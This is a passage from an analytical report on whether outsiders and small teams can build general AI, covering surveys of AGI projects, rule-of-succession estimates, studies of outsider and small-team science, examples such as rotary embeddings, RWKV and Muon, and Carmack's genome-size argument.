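The founders who adopted the dominant method also had by far the most money, so these seven cases can't show whether method or money mattered more. At least one other project, the Human Brain Project, was well funded but tried a different method, which makes it a useful comparison. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) listed 72 active projects. The four largest were OpenAI, DeepMind, and two efforts in Lausanne to simulate brains, Blue Brain and the Human Brain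 Project. The Human Brain Project had a budget of $1 billion over ten years from 2013, more than OpenAI received in its early years.

OpenAI and DeepMind became frontier laboratories, but neither brain project produced a general AI system, so a large budget wasn't enough. The comparison is imperfect because the Human Brain Project involved about 140 institutions and also aimed to study diseases and reduce animal experiments.

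Hawkins and Grand took the brain or an animal as their model, as did at least a dozen of the 72 projects. Brains are an attractive model because they are the only general intelligence that everyone agrees exists, but it is hard to decide what to copy. Deep learning also began as an imitation of neurons, but its developers kept very little of the biology and judged each change by whether the network made fewer errors. Hawkins and Grand kept much more of the biology and had less evidence of which parts they needed.

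### Measuring progress

Few of the small teams began with a test that their rivals also took. Grand had no test, Voss's company wrote its own, and Numenta designed the benchmark on which its software did best. Carmack began with Sega games that nobody else was using. Knoop and Chollet are the exception, though Ndea hasn't published a score on their test.

This pattern fits the cases well, but causation could run in either direction. A team may waste years on a method that doesn't work because it has no shared test, or it may avoid shared tests because its method doesn't work. In either case, outsiders can't learn much from the fact that a project hasn't reported results.

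Javed points out that a new method usually does worse at first, which is a reasonable defence of avoiding shared tests for a while. Neural networks did worse than other methods on many tasks for decades. A founder who accepts this defence can still say in advance what result would count against the idea. Carmack's proposed sequence of eight games would set such a condition, because the new program would have to beat a specified rival program.

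### Researchers who leave

When Sutton and Javed left Keen, it lost a third of the research team it had in 2025.

Numenta had a similar loss much earlier, when its co-founder Dileep George left. In 2010 he helped start Vicarious, another company aiming for general intelligence. By 2020 Vicarious had perhaps 30 to 50 people, according to Fitzgerald and colleagues, while Numenta's project had perhaps 5 to 15. Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought Vicarious in 2022 for its robotics business.

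But large laboratories lose important people too. Amodei, Olah and Brown all left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, and OpenAI carried on because it had many others who could do similar work. University projects are at least as vulnerable as Keen to losing a leader. Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute the decline in academic projects between 2017 and 2020 mainly to leaders moving on. One of those leaders, Stuart Shapiro, retired, and his project SNePS became inactive.

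Carmack is the only outsider who clearly depended on an academic who left. More generally, any departure hurts a team as small as six. Grand avoids this problem by working alone, but his project stops whenever he has to stop working on it.

### Tools, products and George Hotz

Most of the small teams have drifted towards making things for other people to use. Numenta sells software for running language models, and its nonprofit wants to offer a platform for developers. Voss automated phone calls. Keen published instructions for building its robot, and Knoop and Chollet run a contest.

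For Numenta, this is partly a retreat, since language models learn in a way that Hawkins rejected. But founders also need income, and engineers are good at making tools. Making tools is a bad sign only if it replaces the research. Brockman built tools too, and OpenAI still pursued general intelligence.

George Hotz went straight to building tools. He became famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone, and might easily have followed Carmack's path. Instead he founded comma.ai, which makes driving software. Fortune (2017) described his system driving an Acura at 55 miles an hour outside San Francisco, using a smartphone in a box under the mirror. His newer company, tiny corp, created tinygrad, a framework for building neural networks, according to the introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*.

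In March 2026 Hotz was trying to raise $20 million for tiny corp, the same amount that Carmack had raised for Keen, but he planned to run existing AI models, whereas Carmack's money was for research. TBPN Digest (2026) reported that Hotz wanted to buy an $11.5 million building in Oregon and 3,000 AMD graphics cards at about $2,500 each, for a total of about $19 million. He planned to earn $600,000 a month by running the models for paying users. He also dismissed the idea that AGI is a definite threshold.

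Hotz once expected a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself so quickly that it goes from roughly human ability to vastly more in a very short time. Writing as geohot (2026), in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, he recalled becoming convinced of this after reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. He changed his mind after making hardware at comma.ai, which he found very hard. Suppliers send the wrong part, a device fails at random after 20 minutes, or a chip warps in the oven that solders it to the board. Making a chip takes three months even though people do very little of the work, and a ship from China takes three weeks however clever the software is.

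These are good reasons to expect AI to change the physical world more slowly than it changes software. They're weaker reasons to doubt rapid progress in the software itself, because someone who finds a better training method can use it on existing chips. In mathematics, which also doesn't require shipping anything, language models went from poor to excellent in a few years. Hotz's argument doesn't address whether a small team could build a general intelligence. He still thinks that machines, or some hybrid of machines and people, will probably succeed humanity in the long run.

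Hotz never started a company to build AGI, so he can't be counted among the failed attempts. But he had the skills, and once had the beliefs, that might have led him to try. If engineers who come to think the problem is too hard, or the wrong one, tend not to start, those who do start will be unusually optimistic. They will then tend to overestimate their chances, even if they are honest.

### Counting the less famous attempts

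Five small teams make a very short list, and everyone on it was famous before starting. In 2017, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies threats to civilisation, made the first serious attempt to count all AGI projects. His *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* identified 45, using earlier technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference papers, two online lists and web searches.

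Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code. They found 72 active projects. Most of the increase came from a more thorough search, since they now knew of 70 projects that had been active in 2017. Of the 39 projects new to the survey, 25 came from Crunchbase or GitHub.

| Approximate full-time staff | Active projects in 2020 |
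|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 30 |
| 5 to 15 | 23 |
| 15 to 30 | 13 |
| 30 to 50 | 2 |
| 50 or more | 4 |

By this count, 66 of the 72 projects had small teams. The smallest seem to have been one person's hobby. Private companies ran 39 of the 72, at least in part, and 37 of those 39 had no more than about thirty people. One was GoodAI in Prague. Its founder, Marek Rosa, was a computer-game entrepreneur like Carmack, and he said he had wanted to build general AI since he was 15.

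The list is still incomplete. Neither Grand nor Carmack is among the 72, although both were working on the problem in 2020 and Carmack had publicly announced it. A careful search that missed two of the best-known programmers in the games industry probably also missed many lesser-known people. The researchers also searched mainly in English.

On the other hand, the list may include projects that shouldn't count as attempts. The researchers set aside another 39 projects, most of them small companies, that said they were working on AGI but showed little sign of it. They suspected that some were using the term to attract attention.

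Of the 70 projects active in 2017, 13 were inactive by 2020. Seven of the 13 were university projects, and only two were small private companies, Real AI in Hong Kong and VICTOR in the United States. Most of the small companies therefore survived, but the survey counted a project as active if it had published any update in the previous three years, whether or not the update showed progress. The projects counted as active included Brain2Bot, which had closed in 2019; Uber's AI laboratory, which Uber had already shut; and Astrum, which may have had no full-time staff left after its founder took a job elsewhere.

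Information about the projects is patchier after 2020. Vicarious, the most prominent of the private companies after OpenAI, ended up as part of a robotics business. Pei Wang of Temple University suggested in 2011 that his system NARS might reach human level by 2021, and the company ORBAI intended to reach AGI by 2025. Both dates have passed, and neither has shown a system that meets its goal. There is no public evidence that any other small project in the survey has done so.

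### What no successes in *n* attempts implies

If nobody has succeeded in *n* attempts, it would be silly to conclude that the chance is zero. A standard alternative is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. You begin by treating every possible success rate *p*, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. A rate of *p* would produce *n* failures in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so you give each rate that much weight and take the average:

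∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

Another approach is to find the highest success rate, *p*, at which *n* failures in *n* attempts would not be surprising. If "surprising" means a probability below 5%, this upper limit is the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *n* is reasonably large, the limit is close to 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

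The success rate depends on what you count as an attempt. The two GCRI surveys together cover 85 different projects, or 79 small ones if you exclude the six largest.

| Class of attempts | *n* | Rule of succession | 95% upper bound (3/*n*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent outsiders with small teams | 5 | 14% | 60% |
| Small private companies active in 2020 | 37 | 2.6% | 8.1% |
| All small projects in the two surveys | 79 | 1.2% | 3.8% |
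| The same, plus the 39 with little sign of work | 118 | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The shortcut is inaccurate for very small numbers of attempts. For five, it gives an upper bound of 60%, but the exact bound is 45%. The estimate from the rule of succession is about 17 times as high in the top row as in the bottom row, although nobody in any row has succeeded. Adding Rosa to the five outsiders would lower their estimate from 14% to 12.5%.

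Narrowing the class further makes the answer even more absurd. Carmack is the only person who has written *Doom* and then tried to build AGI. Before he began, there had been no such attempts, so *n* was 0 and the rule would have given him a 50% chance.

The starting assumption is generous because it gives an untested plan to build general intelligence a 50% chance of working, which is implausibly high. With five failures, most of the 14% still comes from that assumption. Even with 79 failures, the rule predicts about one success in another 79 similar projects, which seems far too hopeful. The bottom rows are more useful than the top one, but mainly as rough upper limits.

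The definition of AGI affects the estimate less than the choice of reference class does. Including the six large projects brings the total to 85. If none has succeeded, the rule gives a success rate of 1/87, or 1.1%. If Astra counts as a success for OpenAI, the rate is 2/87, or 2.3%.

The definition of success matters much more. If producing a component that others adopt is enough, Knoop and Chollet's attempt has succeeded and Hawkins's arguably has too, which makes one or two successes out of five. The rule of succession, (successes + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), then gives an estimated success rate of 29% or 43%. Those figures are probably too high for an engineer who isn't famous, but a useful contribution is still a far more realistic goal than general intelligence.

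Yudkowsky once made an informal estimate in an online discussion of a stranger who said he was building an AGI. He thought the probability someone had suggested was too high for a random person on the internet by "maybe five orders of magnitude", or a factor of about 100,000. He said he would have given that sort of probability to Eurisko destroying the world, back when its creator, Douglas Lenat, was the first person to try to build anything self-improving. Another participant then accepted one in ten million as plausible.

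Under the rule of succession, it would take ten million failures to produce a number that low, so the estimate must come from a view about how hard the problem is and how little an unknown hobbyist brings to it, rather than from counting. Yudkowsky was also talking about the chance that a homemade project would destroy the world, which isn't quite the same as the chance that it would work. His figure doesn't apply to Carmack, who is not an unknown hobbyist.

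### Missing, unfinished and related attempts

Missing attempts bias these estimates upwards. People remember Carmack's attempt because he was famous, and they would remember an unknown programmer's only if it succeeded. Nearly all the missing attempts are therefore failures, and counting them would lower the estimated rate. But most would be by people with less money and experience than Carmack, so they would be weak evidence about his chances.

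Unfinished attempts bias them the other way. Hawkins's project, Voss, Grand, Carmack, and Knoop and Chollet are all still going, and it isn't fair to mark an exam while the candidates are writing. One remedy is to count years instead of attempts. By late 2026 the five had put in roughly 21, 25, 26, 7 and 2 years, or 81 altogether. With no successes in 81 years, the upper bound is 3/81, or 3.7% a year. Over the decade that Carmack allowed himself, that comes to

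1 − (1 − 0.037)¹⁰ ≈ 31%

This is lower than the 45% for five completed attempts, but it assumes that a year of work was as promising in 2003 as in 2026. A year of work is almost certainly more promising now because computers are much better, although the rise of the large laboratories makes it harder to be first.

Only one project can be the first to build a general intelligence, so the competitors' chances of being first can't add up to more than 100%. If 79 small projects were competing, their average chance could be at most 1/79, or 1.3%, even if OpenAI, Google and everyone else had no chance. The average therefore can't be as high as the 3.8% upper bound, though a single project's chance could be well above the average.

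The attempts also aren't independent of one another. If copying the brain is the wrong approach, a dozen of the surveyed projects will fail for the same reason, so their failures would be closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve. Some projects share people or ideas. Ben Goertzel led OpenCog and SingularityNET, and a Temple University project called ANSNA borrowed from both Hawkins's HTM and Wang's NARS.

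This matters for judging whether Carmack's chance was "a couple percent", as he estimated, or closer to 0.1%, at which his bet would probably be a poor one. If every small project had a 2% chance, all 79 would fail about 20% of the time, compared with about 92% if each had a 0.1% chance. Someone who began with even odds between the two figures would now favour the lower one by about 4.5 to 1. But if the 79 projects overlap enough to amount to only 20 independent attempts, the odds fall to about 1.5 to 1, which is little reason to reject Carmack's figure.

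## How often outsiders and small teams make advances in science and in AI

Few outsiders have tried to build general intelligence, but many scientists have worked outside their own field or in small teams, and several large studies have measured how they did. We can't use these studies to estimate the odds of building a whole general intelligence, but they are more relevant to Carmack's modest hope of contributing something.

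### Solving someone else's problem

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a reliable way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the board that judged the entries, expected the answer to come from astronomy. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire, solved the problem with a clock.

*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) examined 166 scientific problems that 26 companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes to anyone who can solve their problems. The companies' own scientists had already failed to solve most of them. The average prize was about $30,000, and people outside the companies solved 49 of the problems, or 30%.

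The researchers asked solvers to rate from 1 to 7 how far the problem was from their own field. Each step away raised the odds of winning by 3.3%, or by about a fifth over the whole scale. The effect is modest and comes from only 320 people, 39 of them winners. When the researchers left out everyone who had worked in a team, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

Few of these outsiders were amateurs. In the survey, 65% had a PhD and 19% had another advanced degree. Nearly three-quarters of the winners had adapted a solution that they or someone else had already developed. The typical winner was therefore a specialist who applied a method from one field to another, like the physicist who used electromagnetism to solve what a company had thought was a chemistry problem. Carmack also brought a speciality, getting the most out of hardware, but it helped him less in research than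 it had in games.

The companies had also posted problems that their own experts couldn't solve. Outsiders may do well on such problems without being better in general, and experts in AI still have problems they can solve. Even in these favourable conditions, only 59 (about 6%) of the 993 people who submitted a solution ever won.

### When a leading scientist dies

Outsiders may also stay away from a field because its leaders seem hard to challenge. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this idea using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still active in research. They compared these scientists' 3,076 narrow subfields with about 31,000 similar subfields whose eminent scientist was still alive.

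After a star died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group, and everyone else published 8.6% more. The extra papers were unusually good, at least by citations, since the number in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38% while the number of little-cited papers didn't rise. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before.

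The stars don't seem to have kept newcomers out deliberately. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award federal research grants, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think newcomers were reluctant to challenge such prominent scientists, since more of them arrived after the death of a star who had been especially accomplished.

This gives some support to Carmack's complaint about fashions in AI by showing that a field can discourage people who have something to add. But the newcomers were mostly established scientists from other fields, and their papers didn't overturn the subfield's accepted ideas. The study also counts only newcomers' published papers, so it can't show how many people tried to enter and failed.

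### Small teams and disruption

The best-known evidence in favour of small teams comes from Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*. They used a measure called the disruption index, which is high when later researchers cite a paper without also citing the work it was based on:

*D* = (*F* − *B*) ÷ (*F* + *B* + *R*)

*F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. *B* is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and *R* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

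Suppose that 12 later papers cite only the new paper, 4 cite it along with its references, and 24 cite only the references. Then *D* is (12 − 4) ÷ 40, or 0.2. The highest possible score is 1, when all the later papers cite only the new paper, and the lowest is −1. Important work can still score low. Wolfgang Ketterle shared a Nobel Prize for producing a new state of matter that theorists had predicted long before, but his paper scores low because people who cite it usually cite the earlier work too.

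Wu and colleagues applied the index to about 42 million papers, as well as to patents and software projects. As teams grew from one person to fifty, the average disruption ranking of their work fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. A solo author was as likely as a team of five to write one of the most-cited 5% of papers, and 72% more likely to write one of the most disruptive 5%. About two-thirds of the effect remained when they compared papers by the same author and allowed for differences in subject. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, the version published in *Nature* in 2019, covers more than 65 million works.

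This pattern may not favor a company with six researchers, because engineering and computing were exceptions to it. Wu and colleagues attributed this to their data on papers, which covered journals but not the conferences where those fields publish much of their work. AI researchers also publish mainly at conferences, so the study is least informative about AI. Small teams with government grants were also no more disruptive than large ones, so being small can't be enough by itself.

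### A dispute about the measure

A more basic problem is that the index depends on how many references a paper has. Suppose the paper in the example had one more reference, to a very popular article. Three of the 12 later papers also cite that article, and so do 60 papers that weren't counted before. Now *F* is 9, *B* is 7 and *R* is 84, so *D* falls from 0.2 to 0.02, although the research is the same.

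Reference lists have become much longer, growing in *Nature* from an average of 7 references in 1970 to 51 in 2020 (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*). Teams grew over the same decades, so larger teams could appear less disruptive just because they published later. When Petersen and colleagues allowed for this in an analysis of 7.8 million articles, disruption rose slightly with team size.

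Lin, Li and Wu replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025) that the critics had counted citations for only five years after publication. Small teams' papers tend to take longer to get noticed. When Lin, Li and Wu reran the critics' models with citations from ten years or more, small teams' papers again scored as more disruptive.

Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried 320 combinations of the choices on which the two sides had differed. Small teams were significantly more disruptive in 222 and large teams in 38. Of the 60 combinations they considered most defensible, 58 favoured small teams. But the average difference between a team of two and a team of seven was only about 5% of a standard deviation. The gap between an author in the top tenth for disruption and a typical author was about six times as large.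 Disruption therefore seems to depend far more on who is on a team than on its size.

In October 2026, Huang and Xie proposed a different remedy in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They score a paper against each of its references separately and average the results, so a long reference list no longer lowers the score. Across 47 million papers, the average score rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new measure also ranked Nobel Prize papers and other recognised breakthroughs above ordinary papers far more reliably than the old index, which did worse than chance on a list of landmark physics papers.

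However, the new measure seems to give popular papers higher scores. If a paper has 1,000 citations, one of its references has 100, and 5% of the papers that cite it also cite that reference, the formula gives (950 − 50) ÷ (950 + 50 + 50), or 0.86. If the paper had only 100 citations and the same 5% overlap, it would score (95 − 5) ÷ (95 + 5 + 95), or 0.46. Prize-winning breakthroughs and the work of large teams are usually heavily cited, so some of the new result may reflect popularity rather than disruption.

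On either measure, team size has a small effect on a single paper. If a team of ten is only slightly more disruptive than one person, ten people working separately might produce a greater number of disruptive papers between them. Funders therefore have a reason to back many small teams without expecting much from any one of them.

### The rising cost of reaching the frontier

Scientists have been moving towards teamwork for decades. Papers in science and engineering averaged 1.9 authors in the mid-1950s and 3.5 by 2000. Even in mathematics, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%. In the 1950s the most heavily cited papers were more likely to come from solo authors, but by 2000 a paper with several authors was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations.

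These figures are discouraging for someone like Steve Grand, who works alone. They are only weak evidence against Keen, which counts as a team here because it has two or more people.

Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, offers an explanation for the trend. Researchers have to learn what earlier ones discovered, so as knowledge accumulates, each generation has to study for longer or specialise more narrowly. Specialists then need one another's expertise. For example, Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor designed the architecture of the first microprocessor but didn't know how to turn it into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin, who did.

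Jones tested this with US patents. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999, and it rose in all 36 areas of technology he examined. He also found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors in public records, and their age at first patent was rising by about eight months per decade.

AI has been a partial exception, since Carmack caught up on much of it from about 40 papers and Brockman retrained in three months. Deep learning reduced how much newcomers had to learn by making a lot of older knowledge unnecessary. Someone who built a translation system in 2018 no longer had to master decades of work on grammar rules and phrase tables. But training a frontier model takes much more than those papers, including expertise in chips, networks and data, and few people know all of it well.

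### Rotary position embeddings

Some widely used parts of language models came from individuals. A transformer compares the words in a text without regard to their order unless its designers add that information. Jianlin Su, who had studied mathematics and worked for the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology, found an elegant way to add it.

His method, rotary position embedding, treats the numbers that represent a word as pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the word's position. If each position adds 0.1 radians, the seventh word turns by 0.7 and the tenth by 1.0, and the comparison between them depends only on the difference, 0.3. Two words three places apart therefore have the same relationship anywhere in the text. Other pairs rotate at other speeds, which helps the network distinguish short distances from long ones.

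Su explained the idea on his Chinese-language blog and then, with five colleagues, in *RoFormer* (2021). On a standard test of translation from English to German, the method raised the score only from 27.3 to 27.5. But EleutherAI, a group of mostly volunteer researchers, tried it in larger language models, found that the models learned faster, and used it in its own model, GPT-J. Google adopted it for PaLM and Meta for Llama, and it became the usual choice in open models. DeepSeek's V3 uses Su's method in the 64 numbers it stores to record a word's position. Su later joined Moonshot.

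### RWKV

Bo Peng is closer to the outsiders in this report. He studied physics in Hong Kong, worked in quantitative trading and started a smart-lamp business before he designed RWKV, an alternative to the transformer. Instead of a cache that grows with the text, RWKV keeps a summary of fixed size, which it updates after each word. In simplified form,

new summary = decay × old summary + contribution of the new word

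If the decay is 0.9, a word's contribution falls to about 12% after 20 more words and almost to nothing after 100. Different parts of the summary decay at different rates, so some retain information much longer. Older networks of this type were slow to train because they had to process words one at a time, but Peng arranged the calculation so that most of the training could run in parallel.

Peng and some 30 co-authors reported in *RWKV* (2023) that they had trained RWKV models with up to 14 billion parameters that did about as well on standard tests as transformers of similar size. They acknowledged that the model's fixed-size summary of earlier text can lose details that a transformer could look up. Stability AI, a company known for image generators, provided the computing.

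RWKV has enthusiastic users, and in 2023 it became a project of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. The leading laboratories haven't replaced the transformer with RWKV. Alibaba and Moonshot have built models that mix ordinary attention with layers that keep a fixed-size summary, but those layers come mainly from related academic research. Peng stayed independent, co-founded a company to commercialise RWKV, and has kept releasing new versions.

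### Muon

Keller Jordan worked on optimisers, the rules that turn a network's errors into changes to its weights. The standard optimiser, AdamW, adjusts the size of each weight's change separately, while Jordan's, Muon, works on a whole table of weights at once. The raw change to a table is often strong in a few directions and weak in the rest, perhaps 10 in one and 0.1 in another. Muon makes these strengths roughly equal so that the network also learns from the weak directions. Calculating this exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very quickly.

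Jordan tested Muon in a public race to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight GPUs. In October 2024, Muon cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. This was more convincing than the usual comparison in a research paper, where the inventor of the new method also decides how much effort to put into the old one. In the race, anyone who thought the old method could do better could prove it by using it to set a record.

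Jordan described Muon in a blog post instead of a paper, and OpenAI hired him. In early 2025 Moonshot's researchers, including Su, reported that Muon needed about half as much computing as AdamW to reach the same accuracy. The company then used a modified version to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Kaiyue Wen and colleagues carefully tuned the rival methods and found that optimisers like Muon were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for small models but only 1.1 times as fast for a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

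Muon was also partly a group effort. Jordan credited several collaborators, including Jeremy Bernstein of MIT, whose theoretical work had suggested the fast calculation. Jordan had already published research on neural networks, and Su was working at an AI company, so only Peng came from a different career.

People know about all three inventions because they worked. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) gives some idea of the failures. Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many published modifications to the transformer under the same conditions, and most made no meaningful difference. Those ideas had already looked good enough to publish, so the success rate for everything people try must be even lower.

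### Eight authors at Google

The transformer itself came from a small team, Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, who introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). One of them, Aidan Gomez, was an undergraduate intern. Researchers had already added attention, which lets a network focus on the relevant words, to networks that read a sentence in order. The team kept the attention and removed the reading in order. Their system beat the previous best score for English-to-German translation by more than two points, a much larger gain than Su's.

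They trained the larger version for three and a half days on eight GPUs, which is

3.5 × 24 × 8 = 672 GPU-hours

DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took about 4,000 times as many GPU-hours as training the original Transformer in 2017, on much faster chips. A small company could easily have afforded the Transformer run. But the team also had Google's software, enough computing power for all the earlier experiments, and colleagues who had spent years on translation. According to Wired's history of the project, Noam Shazeer joined after overhearing some of the others discuss it in a corridor, and his version of the code made a big difference.

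Eight people at Google invented the transformer, but that doesn't show what they could have done without Google. Their later work gives some evidence. By 2023 all eight had left, most of them to start companies, including Cohere, Character.AI and Sakana AI. None of these companies had overtaken the largest laboratories by late 2026, although their founders had excellent credentials and many of them raised far more money than Carmack. Shazeer returned to Google in 2024.

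### From a component to a whole system

Su, Peng and Jordan show that one person can still start something the whole field uses, or at least takes seriously, without building a frontier model. Other people already had working models, and a laboratory could add Su's method to one by changing a few lines of code and see within days whether it helped. InnoCentive's solvers had a similar advantage because each company had already separated one problem from the rest of its work and decided what would count as a solution, and entrants to the ARC Prize have that advantage too.

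Someone building a whole general system has to make every part work together, and can't test one part by adding it to a rival's model. If Monty can't read, the reason may be that reference frames are the wrong idea, or that the team hasn't built the parts that language needs.

In these three cases, large laboratories made less use of inventions that replaced more of the existing system. Su changed how a transformer represents position, and nearly everyone adopted the change. Jordan replaced the optimiser, and some large laboratories followed. Peng replaced attention, the transformer's central part, and had to train complete models on donated computing to show that his design worked. Three cases can't establish a rule, but there is good reason to expect one, because a laboratory takes a bigger risk when it replaces more of a system that already works.

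Hawkins and Voss want to replace almost everything, so by this reasoning their ideas are the hardest kind to get adopted. Carmack has more choice, because Keen uses ordinary neural networks. If Keen found a fix for catastrophic forgetting that worked in other people's networks, a laboratory could test it on a small language model within days. If the fix worked only in a program that learned from scratch by playing games, Keen would probably have to build most of the general system itself before anyone else had a reason to switch.

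## Whether general intelligence is a short program that one person could write

Having to build most of a general system yourself would be less daunting if the system were small, and Carmack thinks it is. He told Dallas Innovates that the source code for AGI would be "a few tens of thousands of lines", which one person could write. By his count the Chrome browser has 20 to 30 million lines, more than anyone could type in a lifetime. He admitted that the smart money was still on a team of researchers. But he had an argument, which starts from the size of the human genome:

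1. Human DNA contains the instructions for building a human brain, and human brains are generally intelligent.
2. All of a person's DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information. The part that specifies the brain is about 40 megabytes, and even that is loosely written.
3. So 40 megabytes of instructions are enough to produce general intelligence.
4. A programmer who knew what those instructions achieve could write the equivalent in a few tens of thousands of lines.

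### From 40 megabytes to 30,000 lines

Carmack's gigabyte is about right. Human DNA has roughly 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record:

3.1 billion × 2 bits ÷ 8 = 775 million bytes

He didn't explain where the 40 megabytes came from, but the figure is reasonable. Chris Rands and colleagues at Oxford estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves only about 8.2% of the human genome, while changes to the rest seem to do little harm. That 8.2% comes to about 64 megabytes for the whole body, so the brain's share could well be 40 or less.

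A line of code is perhaps 40 characters long, and each character takes one byte:

40,000,000 ÷ 40 = 1,000,000 lines

If "a few tens of thousands" means 30,000, Carmack's program would have to be about 33 times shorter than a million lines. The real gap may be wider, because code is repetitive. Compression software can typically reduce source code to about a quarter of its size, but it hardly shrinks DNA at all. If a line of code carries only ten bytes of information, 40 megabytes is equivalent to four million lines, and his program would have to be about 130 times shorter than that.

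A programmer working alone who finishes 50 lines a day, 250 days a year, would write 30,000 lines in less than two and a half years, but a million lines would take 80 years. A team of thirty working at the same rate could write a million lines in about three years.

A large reduction is plausible, because much of the DNA solves problems that programmers don't have. Cells in an embryo need elaborate chemical signals to grow a nerve fibre to the right place, but a programmer can connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next with a single line. A program also doesn't need a blood supply or a part that controls breathing. But nobody knows how much would be left. Babies are born with an interest in faces and many other drives and reflexes, and a general intelligence might need a long list of these to learn the right things. The size of the genome is much better evidence for "no more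 than a few million lines" than for 30,000.

Treating DNA as a program also leaves out the machine that runs it. DNA runs on a living cell, whose chemistry carries out many steps that the DNA doesn't describe. For example, a gene lists the parts of a protein in order, and physical forces fold them into a working shape. A simulation could in principle replace the cell. Because the relevant laws of physics are short, the whole program might still be fairly short, but it would be far too slow to be practical.

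The genome is therefore good evidence that a fairly short program for general intelligence exists, but weaker evidence for one that is both short and fast enough to use. Making code faster often makes it longer. You can write matrix multiplication, the main calculation in a neural network, in about five lines, but the libraries that do it quickly on a GPU have many thousands.

### Evolution and experience

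A human brain has up to 100 trillion connections. Recording each one in a byte would take 100 terabytes, or 2.5 million times Carmack's 40 megabytes, so DNA can't specify them individually. Growth, chance and experience have to determine almost all of them. Carmack accepts this and calls the brain "a simple program exploited at massive scale". But this means whoever writes the program also has to supply the experience.

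Children get their knowledge from people who already know things, talk to them and choose what to show them next. People who lived 50,000 years ago had nearly the same DNA as we do but no algebra. Humanity did eventually invent algebra without outside help, so the program must be able to get there by itself, but it took humanity a great many brains and a very long time. A small team would need either a shortcut, such as learning from text that people have already written, or a lot of computing power.

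Evolution also had to find the program, and even a short program can be extremely hard to find. A password of 20 random lower-case letters takes a few seconds to type, but there are 26²⁰, or about 2 × 10²⁸, possibilities. A computer trying a billion a second would need about 600 billion years to go through them all. Evolution has been modifying nervous systems for more than 500 million years, in an enormous number of animals.

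Engineers have big advantages over both the password guesser and evolution. A password guesser can't tell how close a wrong guess was, but an engineer can often see what to fix in a learning program that half works. Engineers can also aim for intelligence directly, whereas evolution selected for surviving offspring, and intelligence was at most a means to that. So people may find the program with far less searching than evolution needed, but we can't estimate how much less from the program's length.

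### The short programs that large laboratories already have

Carmack supported his claim by pointing out that the core code for GPT-3, the image generator Imagen and the protein-folding program AlphaFold runs to only thousands of lines each. nanoGPT, a program by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, is even shorter. It can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2 with about 300 lines of code for the model and another 300 for training it.

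One person can write a language model in an afternoon or two, but that doesn't show that one person could produce GPT-6. Those 600 lines depend on software libraries that took many people years to write. Most of the finished product is in the weights, which are expensive to train. At one byte each, the weights of DeepSeek's V3 take up 671 gigabytes, almost 17,000 times Carmack's figure for the brain's share of DNA.

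If Carmack is right that the program is short, AGI won't need a large team of programmers the way a browser does. That removes one reason to expect a small team to fail, but it gives him no advantage over Google, which could write 30,000 lines in a few days if someone there knew what to write. Carmack's chances depend on whether he is more likely than Google's researchers to work that out, and the size of the genome is not evidence either way.

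### Byrnes's simple core

Small teams would be in a much better position if the right program also needed little computing power and little further development. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the program would need little of either.

Byrnes thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack, and that the laboratories are making up for this with huge amounts of computing and labour. He argues from the small size of the genome, as Carmack does, and believes, like Hawkins, that the neocortex uses more or less one learning procedure throughout. But he thinks nobody knows what that procedure is. Neuroscientists have published dozens of incompatible theories of it, and if one were complete and correct, someone could turn it into a simulation that does science and runs companies.

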